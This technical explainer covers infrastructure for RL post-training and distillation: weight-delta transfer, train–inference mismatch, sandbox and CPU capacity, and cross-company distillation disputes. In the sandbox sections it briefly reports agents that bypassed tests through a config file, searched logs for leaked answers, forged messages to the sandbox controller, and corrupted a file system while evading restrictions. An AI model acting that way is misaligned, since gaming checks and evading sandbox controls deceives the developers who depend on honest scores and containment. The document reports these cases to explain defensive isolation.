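The saving also holds for very large models. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* compares a full copy of 1,024 GiB with an average change of 20.3 GiB (about 22 gigabytes). The table uses that average for the trillion-weight model.

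| Link | All weights (1,000 gigabytes) | Changes only (22 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 29 minutes |

Fireworks AI sells remote rollouts, so it benefits if customers believe that distance hardly matters. But it generated the rollouts for Cursor's Composer 2, and Cursor's account supports the claim. *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts the changes to the trillion-weight model at "a handful of gigabytes" per update. The trainer uploaded them to ordinary cloud storage, and each generating cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the weights without connecting directly to the trainer. Training continued through partial and complete outages of the rollout service. Cursor's figure is lower than Fireworks AI's average,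 perhaps because Cursor trained with a 4-bit format, in which even fewer updates change the rounded value.

A chip that has just joined the run still needs a full copy of the weights. These systems store one periodically, so the chip downloads the latest copy and applies the changes made since. A serving site that helps every night would therefore need the 13-minute download at 10 gigabits per second once a night, rather than with every update.

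NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit* describes the method as an optional feature of its training software that supports only rollout weights in unquantized 16-bit formats. Many developers generate rollouts with 8-bit weights, as Chen and colleagues did, and would need other software.

Developers can also send less by using adapters, which are small additional matrices trained while the original weights stay frozen. A matrix with 7,000 rows and 2,000 columns has 14 million weights, while an adapter of rank 32 has 32 × (7,000 + 2,000) = 288,000, about 2% as many. At that ratio, the adapters for a trillion-weight model would have about 20 billion weights, or 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is more than Fireworks AI's average change.

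Adapters may help a serving fleet more by saving memory. If the model in training were the released model plus an adapter, one chip could serve both from a single copy of the main weights, which would solve the memory problem that led Shi and colleagues to reject ROSE's approach. But the adapter limits how much training can change the model. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* compared sixteen open-source libraries for asynchronous training on seven points, including adapter support.

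Relays speed up delivery to many machines. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer split each new version of the weights into pieces and sent them to relay servers, and volunteers began downloading before the whole version had arrived. Delivering 62 gigabytes took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second. At that rate, a full trillion-weight model would take almost four hours. INTELLECT-2 sent complete copies, but if 1% of its 32 billion weights had changed and it had sent only those, at six bytes for each new value and its position, the transfer would have taken about 26 seconds.

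Within one cluster, a developer can send the whole model. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a system in which every training chip sends its part of the model directly to the generating chips that need it.

### The same weights, different probabilities

A generator and a trainer with identical weights can still compute different probabilities for the same token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format where the next number after 2 is 2.015625. Adding half the gap between them, 0.0078125, to 2 gives a result that rounds back to 2, and adding it again changes nothing. But adding the two small numbers together first gives 0.015625, which brings the total to 2.015625.

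The generator produces one token at a time, in batches that may change size, while the trainer processes whole rollouts at once, so the two programs add the same numbers in different orders. The trainer may then treat a rounding difference as a change in the model. *Stale but Stable* (2026) distinguishes this implementation gap from the gap that weight updates create, and notes that the number of updates separating the two programs does not determine the total gap.

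In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to different experts in the two programs, which may make the probabilities differ much more. For Composer 2, Cursor made the generator record which experts it used for each token, and the trainer used the same experts unless its own calculation made a choice look implausible.

Lower precision widens the gap, because a generator that rounds its weights to 8 bits runs a slightly different model from a trainer that uses 16. Cursor avoided this by running the trainer's forward pass in the low-precision format that it wanted for fast inference. But when Cursor used a faster, approximate form of division in that format, training diverged after about 100 updates. Beam's developers computed the most sensitive parts of their model in 32 bits in both the generator and the trainer.

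Using a serving fleet for rollouts makes this harder. A company can take rounding shortcuts when it answers users, because they won't notice slightly different probabilities, but for rollouts the trainer has to copy each shortcut or correct for it.

Google showed in November 2026 that a developer can remove the gap completely, at least on Google's own chips. Zhang and colleagues made the probabilities from the generator and the trainer identical down to the last bit on 64 TPUs. They changed four things:

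1. Within each chip, sums always follow a fixed order and use 32-bit running totals.
2. When several chips each hold part of a sum, every chip adds the parts in the same order.
3. Both programs use the same steps to turn the model's output into a token's probability.
4. The trainer reuses the serving program's forward pass, with separate rules for the backward pass.

They also had the serving program process each finished rollout again as a prompt and recompute its token probabilities. If these differ from the probabilities recorded during generation, the fault is in the serving program. If the two sets match each other but not the trainer's, the discrepancy is between the serving program and the trainer.

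The method works only when both sides have the same weights, so it doesn't address staleness. It also depends on code written specifically for TPUs. A developer whose serving fleet mixes chips from several manufacturers would need matching code for each one, and might still not get identical bits.

### Fourteen Macs and one trainer

The most extreme test so far combined slow links, old weights and different arithmetic. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes how Pluralis Research trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion weights on rollouts from 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto, while a single Nvidia B200 computed the updates. The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching 16 million research abstracts, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

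The Macs downloaded weights from cloud storage and uploaded rollouts to it over ordinary internet connections, without communicating with one another or directly with the trainer. The Macs used 8-bit weights and the trainer used 16-bit weights, on different chips and software. A new version of the weights appeared about every ten minutes. Sending only the changes reduced a typical version from 9 gigabytes to 82 megabytes, because only 0.55% of the 8-bit weights had changed.

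Over 444 updates, the model's success rate on questions it had never seen rose from 29% to 63%. The share of questions it got right at least once in eight attempts rose from 60% to 83%. At the trainer's usual pace of 140 seconds per update, this took about 17 hours.

The trainer rejected rollouts more than three versions old. A typical rollout was two versions, or about eight updates, old when the trainer used it. Less than one version of that lag came from the Macs and their connections, and the rest came from waiting and reuse at the trainer. The trainer used each group of eight rollouts up to three times, and about half of each batch was new. With 13 to 14 Macs, the B200 rarely had to wait for data.

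Miahi chose to run smaller batches than the machines could handle. On an M4 Pro Mac, a batch of 64 rollouts took 486 seconds and a batch of 128 took 978 seconds, so the larger batch finished no more rollouts per hour and would only have made the data older. A developer that borrows serving chips may also find that the batch size that produces the most tokens is not the best one for training.

Before training, Miahi compared the Macs with a conventional system in which one B200 handled both generation and training at 16 bits. On the same frozen weights, the ratio between the trainer's and the generator's probabilities fell outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 for 6.5% of the Macs' tokens, against 3.1% in the conventional system. About a third of these tokens differed by less than 0.02 in probability, because a tiny difference produces a large ratio when a token is unlikely. For example, probabilities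 of 0.0001 and 0.0015 differ by only 0.0014 but give a ratio of 15. Only 0.08% of the Macs' tokens differed by more than 0.2 in probability, against 0.03% in the conventional system.

The trainer therefore filtered tokens by the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. It ignored a token if the probabilities differed by more than 0.2 and the update would have pushed them further apart. It still weighted the remaining tokens by their ratios, capped at 20.

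These measures didn't prevent ordinary training problems. In an earlier run, the model stopped searching and answered from memory, because a correct answer earned the same reward with or without a search, and answering from memory took fewer turns. Miahi fixed this by giving the model more questions that required a search and by changing how the loss treated long answers.

The run shows that a model can learn a useful skill from rollouts made on consumer machines with slow connections, a different number format and weights about eight updates old. Miahi did not train a second copy on rollouts from nearby GPUs, so it is unclear whether those conditions slowed learning. Pluralis also has an interest in the result, since its business is decentralized training.

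An 8-billion-weight model also avoids some of the difficulties of a large one. Each Mac had to hold the whole model, but this limit matters less to a developer with a serving fleet, whose chips already work in groups. Rollout length matters more to such a developer. In the comparison of the two systems, the model wrote only about 1,000 tokens per rollout. A coding agent that writes tens of thousands would take much longer, and the trainer would complete more updates before it finished. A single B200 computed every update, so the run did not test how to keep a large trainer supplied with rollouts.

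Composer 2 is better evidence for large models because it has a trillion weights and learned from long coding rollouts. However, Cursor published no comparison with rollouts from a single site.

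## Sandboxes, verifiers and CPUs

A distant chip with up-to-date weights can generate the text of a rollout, but training an agent to repair software also requires running its commands and scoring the result. Most of this work runs on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. A developer that borrows serving chips at night gets hardly any additional CPUs.

### The life of a sandbox

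Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe the service that runs sandboxes for Amazon's coding agents. Each task consists of a bug report, a copy of a software project and a set of tests. A rollout goes through five steps:

1. A server starts a sandbox from an image, a file that contains the project and all the software it needs. This took a median of 4 seconds when the server already had the image and 17 seconds when it had to fetch it.
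2. The model asks to read a file, edit it or run a command. The sandbox carries out the request and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. Files and running programs stay as they are between turns.
3. When the agent stops, the system extracts its changes to the code.
4. The system starts a second sandbox from the same image, applies the changes there and runs the tests.
5. The system deletes both sandboxes and sends the score to the trainer.

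The second sandbox protects the score from anything else the agent did in the first. The system also leaves out changes to the tests' configuration files, because an earlier agent used one to bypass the tests.

In traces from two groups of training runs, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model. They use hardly any CPU time while they wait, but they still occupy memory.

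Slow sandboxes lengthen every rollout. Each command took 0.28 seconds in *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, and a rollout there needs dozens of commands. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Graviet, Pešut and colleagues at Daytona, which sells sandboxes, compared four ways of running them and found that start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110. For a rollout of 150 actions, the fastest system took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5, not counting the model's own time. Over a million rollouts, the difference comes to 5,316 hours. But DeepSeek's containers, its most common type of sandbox for coding, have a median life of 17.4 minutes, so 19 extra seconds would lengthen a typical one by only about 2%.

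### Why serving chips cannot run them

A GPU is fast because it performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Compilers, package installers and test programs mostly take small, varied steps, each of which depends on the previous one, and were written for CPUs. Patel and AJ expected some future environments to simulate the physical world on GPUs, but noted that AI chips such as the H100 lack much of the graphics hardware this requires.

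GPU servers contain some CPUs, usually one for every two or four accelerators in current designs (Wong and Patel, 2026, *CPUs are Back*). These CPUs keep the accelerators supplied with data, and running sandboxes on them would put code written by a model in training on the same machine as the model's weights.

DeepSeek puts its GPU servers and sandboxes on separate networks and routes all traffic between them through one gateway. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* describes agent behavior that gives good reason for caution. Agents searched log files for leaked answers and forged messages to the program that controls the sandbox. One agent tried to get around the file restrictions with an obscure disk command, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down.

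### Tests, rules and judge models

The verifier that needs the least compute is a rule, such as one that compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the correct answer. This check takes a moment on a CPU and may not need a sandbox.

Coding tasks usually rely on test suites. Kourabi and Patel describe how old bug fixes become tasks in SWE-rebench, a public collection. A fix qualifies only if at least one test fails without it, every such test passes with it, and no other test stops passing. Of 450,000 proposed code changes, 21,336 passed the filters.

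Good tests can give wrong scores if the sandbox differs from the one they were written for. Yan and colleagues ran the reference solutions to 500 tasks under several conditions, and 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no internet access. Two other tasks accepted an empty solution. Such errors reward the wrong behaviour, so a developer that hurriedly adds a different kind of sandbox at night could damage training as well as speed it up.

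For tasks without a single right answer, such as writing or medical advice, a judge model scores the rollout against a rubric, a list of criteria usually written by people. Judges can also check work that has passed its tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a judge that reviews such rollouts and can veto a pass before the reward reaches the trainer.

Judge models do need accelerators, and they suit a serving fleet better than rollouts do. The judge's weights stay fixed during training, so the developer does not have to send the fleet a new version after every update. If the judge is a released model, the serving chips may already have it in memory and would not need to fit a second model.

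How much this helps depends on the judge's size. In the RollPacker experiments, a judge with 7 billion weights accounted for only 7% of the time, so moving it elsewhere would have saved little. The fleet would also have to run the judge reliably. Beam's system fails a rollout if the judge has not replied after several retries, so a similar system would fail good rollouts if serving chips dropped judging requests during a burst of user traffic.

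### From 96 to 960 rollouts

Chen and colleagues reached the limits of their sandboxes, which they rented from Modal, when they trained Qwen3-235B on software bugs. They varied the number of simultaneous rollouts from 96 to 960.

With 960 rollouts in progress, some sandboxes died while starting and others took an hour to start. The team went back to 96, which avoided the failures but produced rollouts too slowly, and later raised the number to 256 and then 360. The generator had 24 GPUs at all three of these settings, so each GPU handled between 4 and 15 rollouts at a time.

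The cause was a resource limit on the team's Modal account. After Modal raised the limit, the team confirmed that large numbers of sandboxes ran reliably. Other companies run far more than 960 sandboxes. Kourabi and Patel report that the infrastructure behind Kimi can run over 10,000 at once, and DeepSeek's peak is about 380,000. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the limits of sandbox technology, but it shows that a quota can keep a developer from using idle GPUs.

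Amazon had a similar problem. Its team first used a hosted service that allowed 1,000 simultaneous sessions by default, but some of the team's later training runs together needed up to 1,728.

A burst of sandbox requests can be harder to handle than a large total number of requests. In one group of Amazon's runs, the system created 1.8 sandboxes per second on average, but requests reached 132 in one second when two runs started together. Such bursts can overload the shared services that assign sandboxes to servers, even when plenty of CPUs are free. In another group of runs, only 69.5% of attempts to start an agent obtained a sandbox, with each retry counted as an attempt, because those services failed during some of the runs. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that starting 256 environments on one server caused contention for its CPUs and disks. Spreading them over two servers brought preparation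 time back to about that of 128 on one.

Borrowed GPUs would cause this kind of burst every evening, since thousands of rollouts could start within minutes of the handover. Amazon now spreads sandboxes over many servers and limits how fast each job can create them.

### Pausing an unfinished rollout

The longest rollout in the Modal experiment took over two hours. Chen and colleagues avoided waiting for such slow rollouts in the run that used partial rollout, which pauses them and resumes them later. With 64 GPUs generating and 32 training, the system paused all unfinished rollouts whenever 64 rollouts had finished or new weights arrived.

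When rollouts can be paused, a sandbox must outlive the batch that created it, and the system must track which sandbox belongs to which rollout. It should also create a sandbox only when a rollout first needs one, since some rollouts never use tools. If a sandbox fails while its rollout is paused, the agent's work is lost. The team found no way to recover it on Modal, so it marked those rollouts as failed. The software also discarded the key-value cache, so every resumed rollout began with a large prefill.

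DeepSeek's design is closer to what a developer borrowing serving chips at night needs. When another job takes a training run's GPUs, the training software signals the sandbox service to pause all of the run's sandboxes. The service freezes a container's programs and moves their memory to disk. For a microVM, a small virtual machine with stronger isolation, it saves a snapshot and shuts the machine down. A paused sandbox resumes automatically at its next request. The developer could pause unfinished rollouts this way each morning instead of keeping thousands of sandboxes in memory all day. DeepSeek's evaluation did not cover pausing, so it is unclear how quickly thousands of sandboxes could resume at once.

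### How many CPUs a run needs

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of sandboxes in use:

sandboxes in use = rollouts started per second × average lifetime of a sandbox.

Beam's training generated over 100 million rollouts in about four weeks, or 41 per second. If every rollout used a sandbox for 17.4 minutes (1,044 seconds), the median for DeepSeek's containers, the run would need

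41 × 1,044 ≈ 43,000 sandboxes.

The number of CPUs needed depends on how tightly the developer packs sandboxes onto servers. Amazon reserves 2 virtual CPUs and 8 GiB of memory for a typical sandbox. A server with 96 virtual CPUs, or 48 physical cores, has enough CPU for 46 of these sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. DeepSeek's peak of 380,000 sandboxes ran on nearly 160 larger servers with about 30,000 cores in total.

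| Packing | Sandboxes per server | Servers for 43,000 sandboxes | Physical cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's reservations | 21 | about 2,050 | about 98,000 |
| DeepSeek at its peak | about 2,400 | about 18 | about 3,400 |

Most of the difference comes from capacity that Amazon reserves but does not use. In a sample of Amazon's sandboxes, programs used 10.5% of the reserved CPU and 1.9% of the reserved memory. DeepSeek allocates its sandboxes more CPU in total than its servers have, because about 90% of them use no more than 5% of their allowance on average. It also reclaims their unused memory. Dense packing can slow tasks that have a time limit. In DeepSeek's tests, other work on the same server delayed such tasks by 45%, and giving them priority on the processor cut the delay to 17%. DeepSeek also sends some of its peak load to rented cloud servers, so its real density may be lower than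 the table shows.

The estimate leaves out bursts in demand. DeepSeek creates about 3 million sandboxes a day, or 35 per second. With the median lifetime, Little's law gives an average of 36,000 in use, about a tenth of the peak. Little's law should use the mean lifetime, which is longer than the median because 1% of sandboxes last over three hours, but even a mean of one hour would give only 125,000. Like a serving fleet, a sandbox fleet must be large enough for peak demand.

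Running rollouts in large, slow batches on borrowed chips also increases the number of sandboxes needed, because each one waits longer for the model. If generation takes up 80% of a sandbox's running time, halving generation speed lengthens that time from 17.4 to about 31 minutes. Starting 41 rollouts per second would then require about 77,000 sandboxes at once instead of 43,000. When memory for sandboxes is scarce, smaller and faster batches may produce more finished rollouts.

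### The supply of CPUs

CPUs have been hard to buy in 2026. Wong and Patel reported in February that leading laboratories were running out of them for reinforcement learning and were competing with cloud companies for ordinary servers. Patel, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dylan Patel on CPU bottleneck*, said at an event with Daytona that Amazon was installing three times as many CPU servers as a year earlier. The market research firm Futurum Group says Intel and AMD have effectively sold out of server processors with many cores. The research firm TrendForce expects server CPU shipments to grow by 31% this year, according to 钛媒体's *Agent改写算力账本，CPU不再是AI服务器的配角？*.

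The best public example of a laboratory's CPU capacity is the Microsoft Fairwater site that serves OpenAI. Wong and Patel put its main GPU cluster at 295 megawatts and the building for CPUs and storage at 48 megawatts, a ratio of about six to one. Patel says 100 megawatts of GPUs used to need one megawatt of CPUs or less.

Other estimates compare the number of CPUs with the number of GPUs. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* puts AI data centres at one CPU for every four to eight GPUs. According to 凤凰网's *代理AI时代，CPU要和GPU“1:1”？* (2026), Bank of America expects the ratio to move from 1:4 for training to 1:2 for serving, and eventually close to 1:1 for agents. These figures include the CPUs that run customers' agents, so they do not isolate the demand from reinforcement learning.

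The forecasts also depend on how densely developers pack their sandboxes. At Amazon's reservations, the example above needs about 4,100 processors if each server has two, or one for every 2.6 of the 10,500 GPUs in Beam's run. At DeepSeek's density, it needs fewer than 40. Part of the shortage may therefore come from software, which a laboratory can fix faster than Intel can build factories.

### What borrowed chips need

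The slowest part of the system limits its output:

finished rollouts per second = the smallest of the generator's rate, sandboxes ÷ average lifetime, and the verifiers' rate.

Suppose DeepSeek lent 154 serving nodes, or 1,232 GPUs, to coding rollouts at night, and each GPU handled 15 rollouts at a time, as in the largest stage of the Modal experiment. The rollouts would need about 18,500 sandboxes, which would fill 880 of Amazon's servers at Amazon's reservations or about 8 of DeepSeek's own. With only 5,000 sandboxes, the rollouts could use about a quarter of the GPUs' capacity.

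Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in their runs, at list prices. A developer that pays for its GPUs should buy more sandboxes than it expects to need, because an idle GPU costs far more than an idle sandbox. If the GPUs are spare, sandboxes and electricity become the main expenses. A company that runs agents for its customers may also have spare CPU servers at night, for the same reason it has spare GPUs.

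Amazon's measurements suggest that when sandboxes work well, they cause only a small part of the delay. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 updates to find what delayed the trainer. Creating sandboxes for rollouts took at most 0.9% of the time per update, and obtaining fresh ones for tests took 4.5% to 6.8%. Running the tests, which faster generation would not shorten, took 8% to 11%, but 38% in an experiment with two test suites per rollout.

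A developer short of CPUs can still use borrowed chips for rollouts on mathematics problems, which need only a rule to check the answer, or for judge models. It could then reserve its sandboxes for the rollouts on its own GPUs.

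## Distillation, synthetic reasoning traces and user sessions as training data

Reinforcement learning rollouts need fresh weights and often a sandbox, but the simplest form of distillation needs neither. A finished model, the teacher, writes answers when the serving chips are idle, and the developer uses those answers days or weeks later to train another model, the student. The teacher's weights never change, so the developer loads them onto the serving chips only once. If the teacher is the model that already answers users, the chips don't need a second model. The unnamed laboratory that Patel and AJ described used its idle serving chips in much this way.

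### Learning from written answers

A synthetic reasoning trace is a model's written solution to a problem, including the intermediate steps. The trainer runs the student over the trace and looks up the probability that the student gave to each of the teacher's tokens:

loss = −average of log(student's probability of the teacher's token)

A token adds 0.1 to the summed loss if the student gave it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the student gave it probability 0.01. The update therefore comes mostly from tokens where the student would have written something else. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text comes from a stronger model.

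The best-known early example is from January 2025, when DeepSeek released small models trained on answers from its reasoning model R1. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student with 7 billion weights scored 55.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after training on 800,000 prompts, and one with 14 billion scored 69.7%. A later student with 8 billion weights, taught by an improved R1, scored 86%, but DeepSeek did not say how many prompts it used.

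In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, which sells model training as a service, trained an 8-billion-weight model on 400,000 problems that a 32-billion-weight model had answered. The smaller model scored 60%. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of problems, so the company estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million problems.

Generating the 400,000 answers took 8.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and training on them took 3.8 × 10²⁰. Generation was 69% of the total, compared with 25% to 45% in the reinforcement learning examples, partly because the teacher was four times as large as the student. Generation's share of chip time would be larger, since decoding leaves many of a chip's arithmetic units idle. A developer could move all of the generation to serving chips.

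### The cost of a million traces

DeepSeek's published decoding speed, which Atlas Cloud reprints, gives a rough price for a million traces of 10,000 tokens each:

1,000,000 × 10,000 = 10 billion tokens

10 billion ÷ 14,800 tokens per second ≈ 676,000 seconds ≈ 188 node-hours

188 node-hours × 8 chips × $2 per chip-hour ≈ $3,000

This assumes that the teacher is about as large as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, that every node always has a full batch, and that the developer keeps every trace. It also ignores prefill, which is reasonable for mathematics problems, where a 10,000-token answer may need only 200 tokens of prompt. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's users sent 608 billion tokens in a day and received 168 billion, or 3.6 tokens in for every token out. An estimate for traces with that much input would have to use the average speed of DeepSeek's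 whole service, which includes the prefill nodes.

Other teams have measured higher speeds for DeepSeek's models on newer software or chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a speed for Nvidia's H100, and the developers of the serving software vLLM report one for the H200.

| Measurement | Output tokens per second per eight-chip node | Node-hours for a million traces | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
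|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, decoding nodes only | 14,800 | 188 | $3,000 |
| DeepSeek, whole service | 8,600 | 324 | $5,200 |
| LMSYS, H100 | 22,300 | 125 | $2,000 |
| vLLM, H200 | 17,600 | 158 | $2,500 |

The assumed rent is at the high end of current prices. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* puts the hourly price of an H200 at $1.22 for the largest cloud companies and $2.05 for a retail customer. However, a developer with enough customers gives up more than the rent, because it could have sold the tokens. At the $1.98 per million output tokens that DeepSeek now charges off-peak for V4 Pro, 10 billion tokens would bring in about $20,000.

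The million traces would use 15% of the 1,230 node-hours that DeepSeek had free on the day it described. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, at 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's spare nodes could have generated that much text in less than a third of a day.

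A data set takes far more computation than its final size implies. Lambert's team used millions of GPU-hours to make synthetic data for Olmo 3, whereas generating 20 billion tokens at DeepSeek's speed would take only about 3,000 GPU-hours. Slower chips and data for other training stages may explain part of the difference, but Lambert says that most distillation uses many tokens to process and refine existing data into a few good training tokens.

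Pretraining text could fill more nights. Writing a tenth of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 20 trillion tokens would take DeepSeek's spare nodes about 30 days.

### Filtering with a verifier

The teacher makes mistakes, so developers often keep only the traces that pass a verifier. Rejected traces take as much compute to generate as accepted ones, because the verifier can only check a finished answer. If the teacher solves half of the problems, collecting a million correct traces takes twice as much compute as generating a million unfiltered ones.

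Filtering can also give the student better examples than the teacher usually produces. A teacher that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The student then learns only from the successful attempts, much as AlphaZero's network learned from moves improved by search.

The method depends on the verifier, most of all when the problems are hard. Suppose that 2% of wrong answers pass:

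| Teacher's success rate | Cost of a million accepted traces | Share of accepted traces that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5,900 | 2% |
| 10% | $25,000 | 15% |
| 5% | $44,000 | 28% |
| 1% | $101,000 | 66% |

Almost all accepted traces from easy problems are correct, but the teacher already solves those problems reliably. On problems it rarely solves, a small flaw in the verifier lets many wrong solutions into the data set. Using spare chips to generate more attempts does not make the verifier more accurate.

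A serving fleet can also help choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. Patel and AJ note that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs in one stage of training Qwen3. Each question had to be new to the model and hard but within its ability, and finding such questions takes a lot of inference. Trying each of 100,000 candidate questions 16 times, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 300 node-hours at DeepSeek's speed. A released model could do this screening at night, although its success rates would only approximate those of the model in training.

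### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on a teacher's solutions gets few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If it makes an error early in a long answer, it soon reaches a situation that the training data didn't cover and makes more errors.

On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the answers. The teacher reads each one and computes the probability that it would have given to every token. The trainer then uses

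score of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and the update makes that token less likely. If both give it 0.5, the score is zero. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small model treated as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

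Reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt, while this method gives one for every token. The trainer can therefore learn from unfinished attempts and needs no verifier. The results for an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which Thinking Machines Lab takes from the Qwen team's report, show how much this can save:

| Training | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from written answers | 55.0% | not reported |
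| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own version of the experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised its student's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that training on written answers would have taken an extra 1.6 million. The method also needs few tasks. A student came close to its teacher's score after 20 updates on different attempts at a single mathematics problem.

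The teacher's part of the work suits serving chips. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and it runs a forward pass over existing text, which is prefill and keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. In the 77,000-prompt run, the teacher performed about half of the operations. The student's weights change, so its attempts raise the same problems of weight transfer and staleness as other rollouts. A developer could avoid these problems by generating a small student's attempts beside the trainer and sending only the text to the serving fleet for scoring.

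The fleet should then return a single number per token, because sending the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens takes much more bandwidth. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a 10,000-token attempt would produce 3 gigabytes, compared with 40 kilobytes for one four-byte number per token. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that avoids most of this traffic. In a test on eight Nvidia B200s, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights learned from a teacher version of itself to reason more briefly, and it kept its performance without any reward for solving tasks.

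### What a student cannot copy

Distillation mostly transfers abilities that some model already has. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten updates, and the company estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less computation. But the reinforcement learning had to be done first. The company explains that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for good strategies, and distillation is quick because it doesn't repeat that search.

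The teacher also has to suit the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the two need compatible ways of reasoning, and that a teacher with higher scores still fails if it offers nothing beyond what the student has seen in training. A student trained on a teacher's written answers may copy the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. Training a model on its own unfiltered output can also make it worse. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers to ordinary chat prompts, the model followed instructions less well at every practical learning rate.

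A student can still surpass its teacher when the developer adds other training. In Interconnects, Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation from Opus checkpoints. He also says distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning at the frontier, because generation takes most of the compute there and the rollouts have to come from the model being trained.

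A developer with the world's strongest model can therefore use spare serving chips to generate good data for its smaller models and filtered data for its next large one. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A developer that is behind has more to gain, because another company's model may be a better teacher than any of its own.

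### Another company's model as the teacher

A company can buy answers from a competitor's service and train on them, which turns the competitor's serving fleet into a source of training data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models, but distillation itself is legal and common.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000, which Lambert considered too small to matter much for its next model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot. It says that Alibaba sought Claude's written reasoning and used it to train its Qwen models.

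Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, if each had the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens that Interconnects assumed when it estimated the size of the February campaigns. At DeepSeek's decoding speed, Alibaba would have spent between $450,000 and $1.1 million in chip time to generate that many tokens itself. Claude may be more expensive to run, but a company of Alibaba's size could afford several times that. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, and for a small laboratory it is, but Alibaba more likely wanted a better teacher than its own models.

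Also in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies distilling American models. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' model development. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its covert, large-scale use in violation of the American companies' terms.

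The dates in their account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. They say the company collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models they list as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used those two only for later versions. The mistake doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a reason for caution about the claim that distillation was central to R1.

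China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In November, a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice at an earlier, private meeting in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

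Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This is only a loose parallel to Alibaba's alleged use of Claude, because Moonshot published Kimi's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids what it says Alibaba did.

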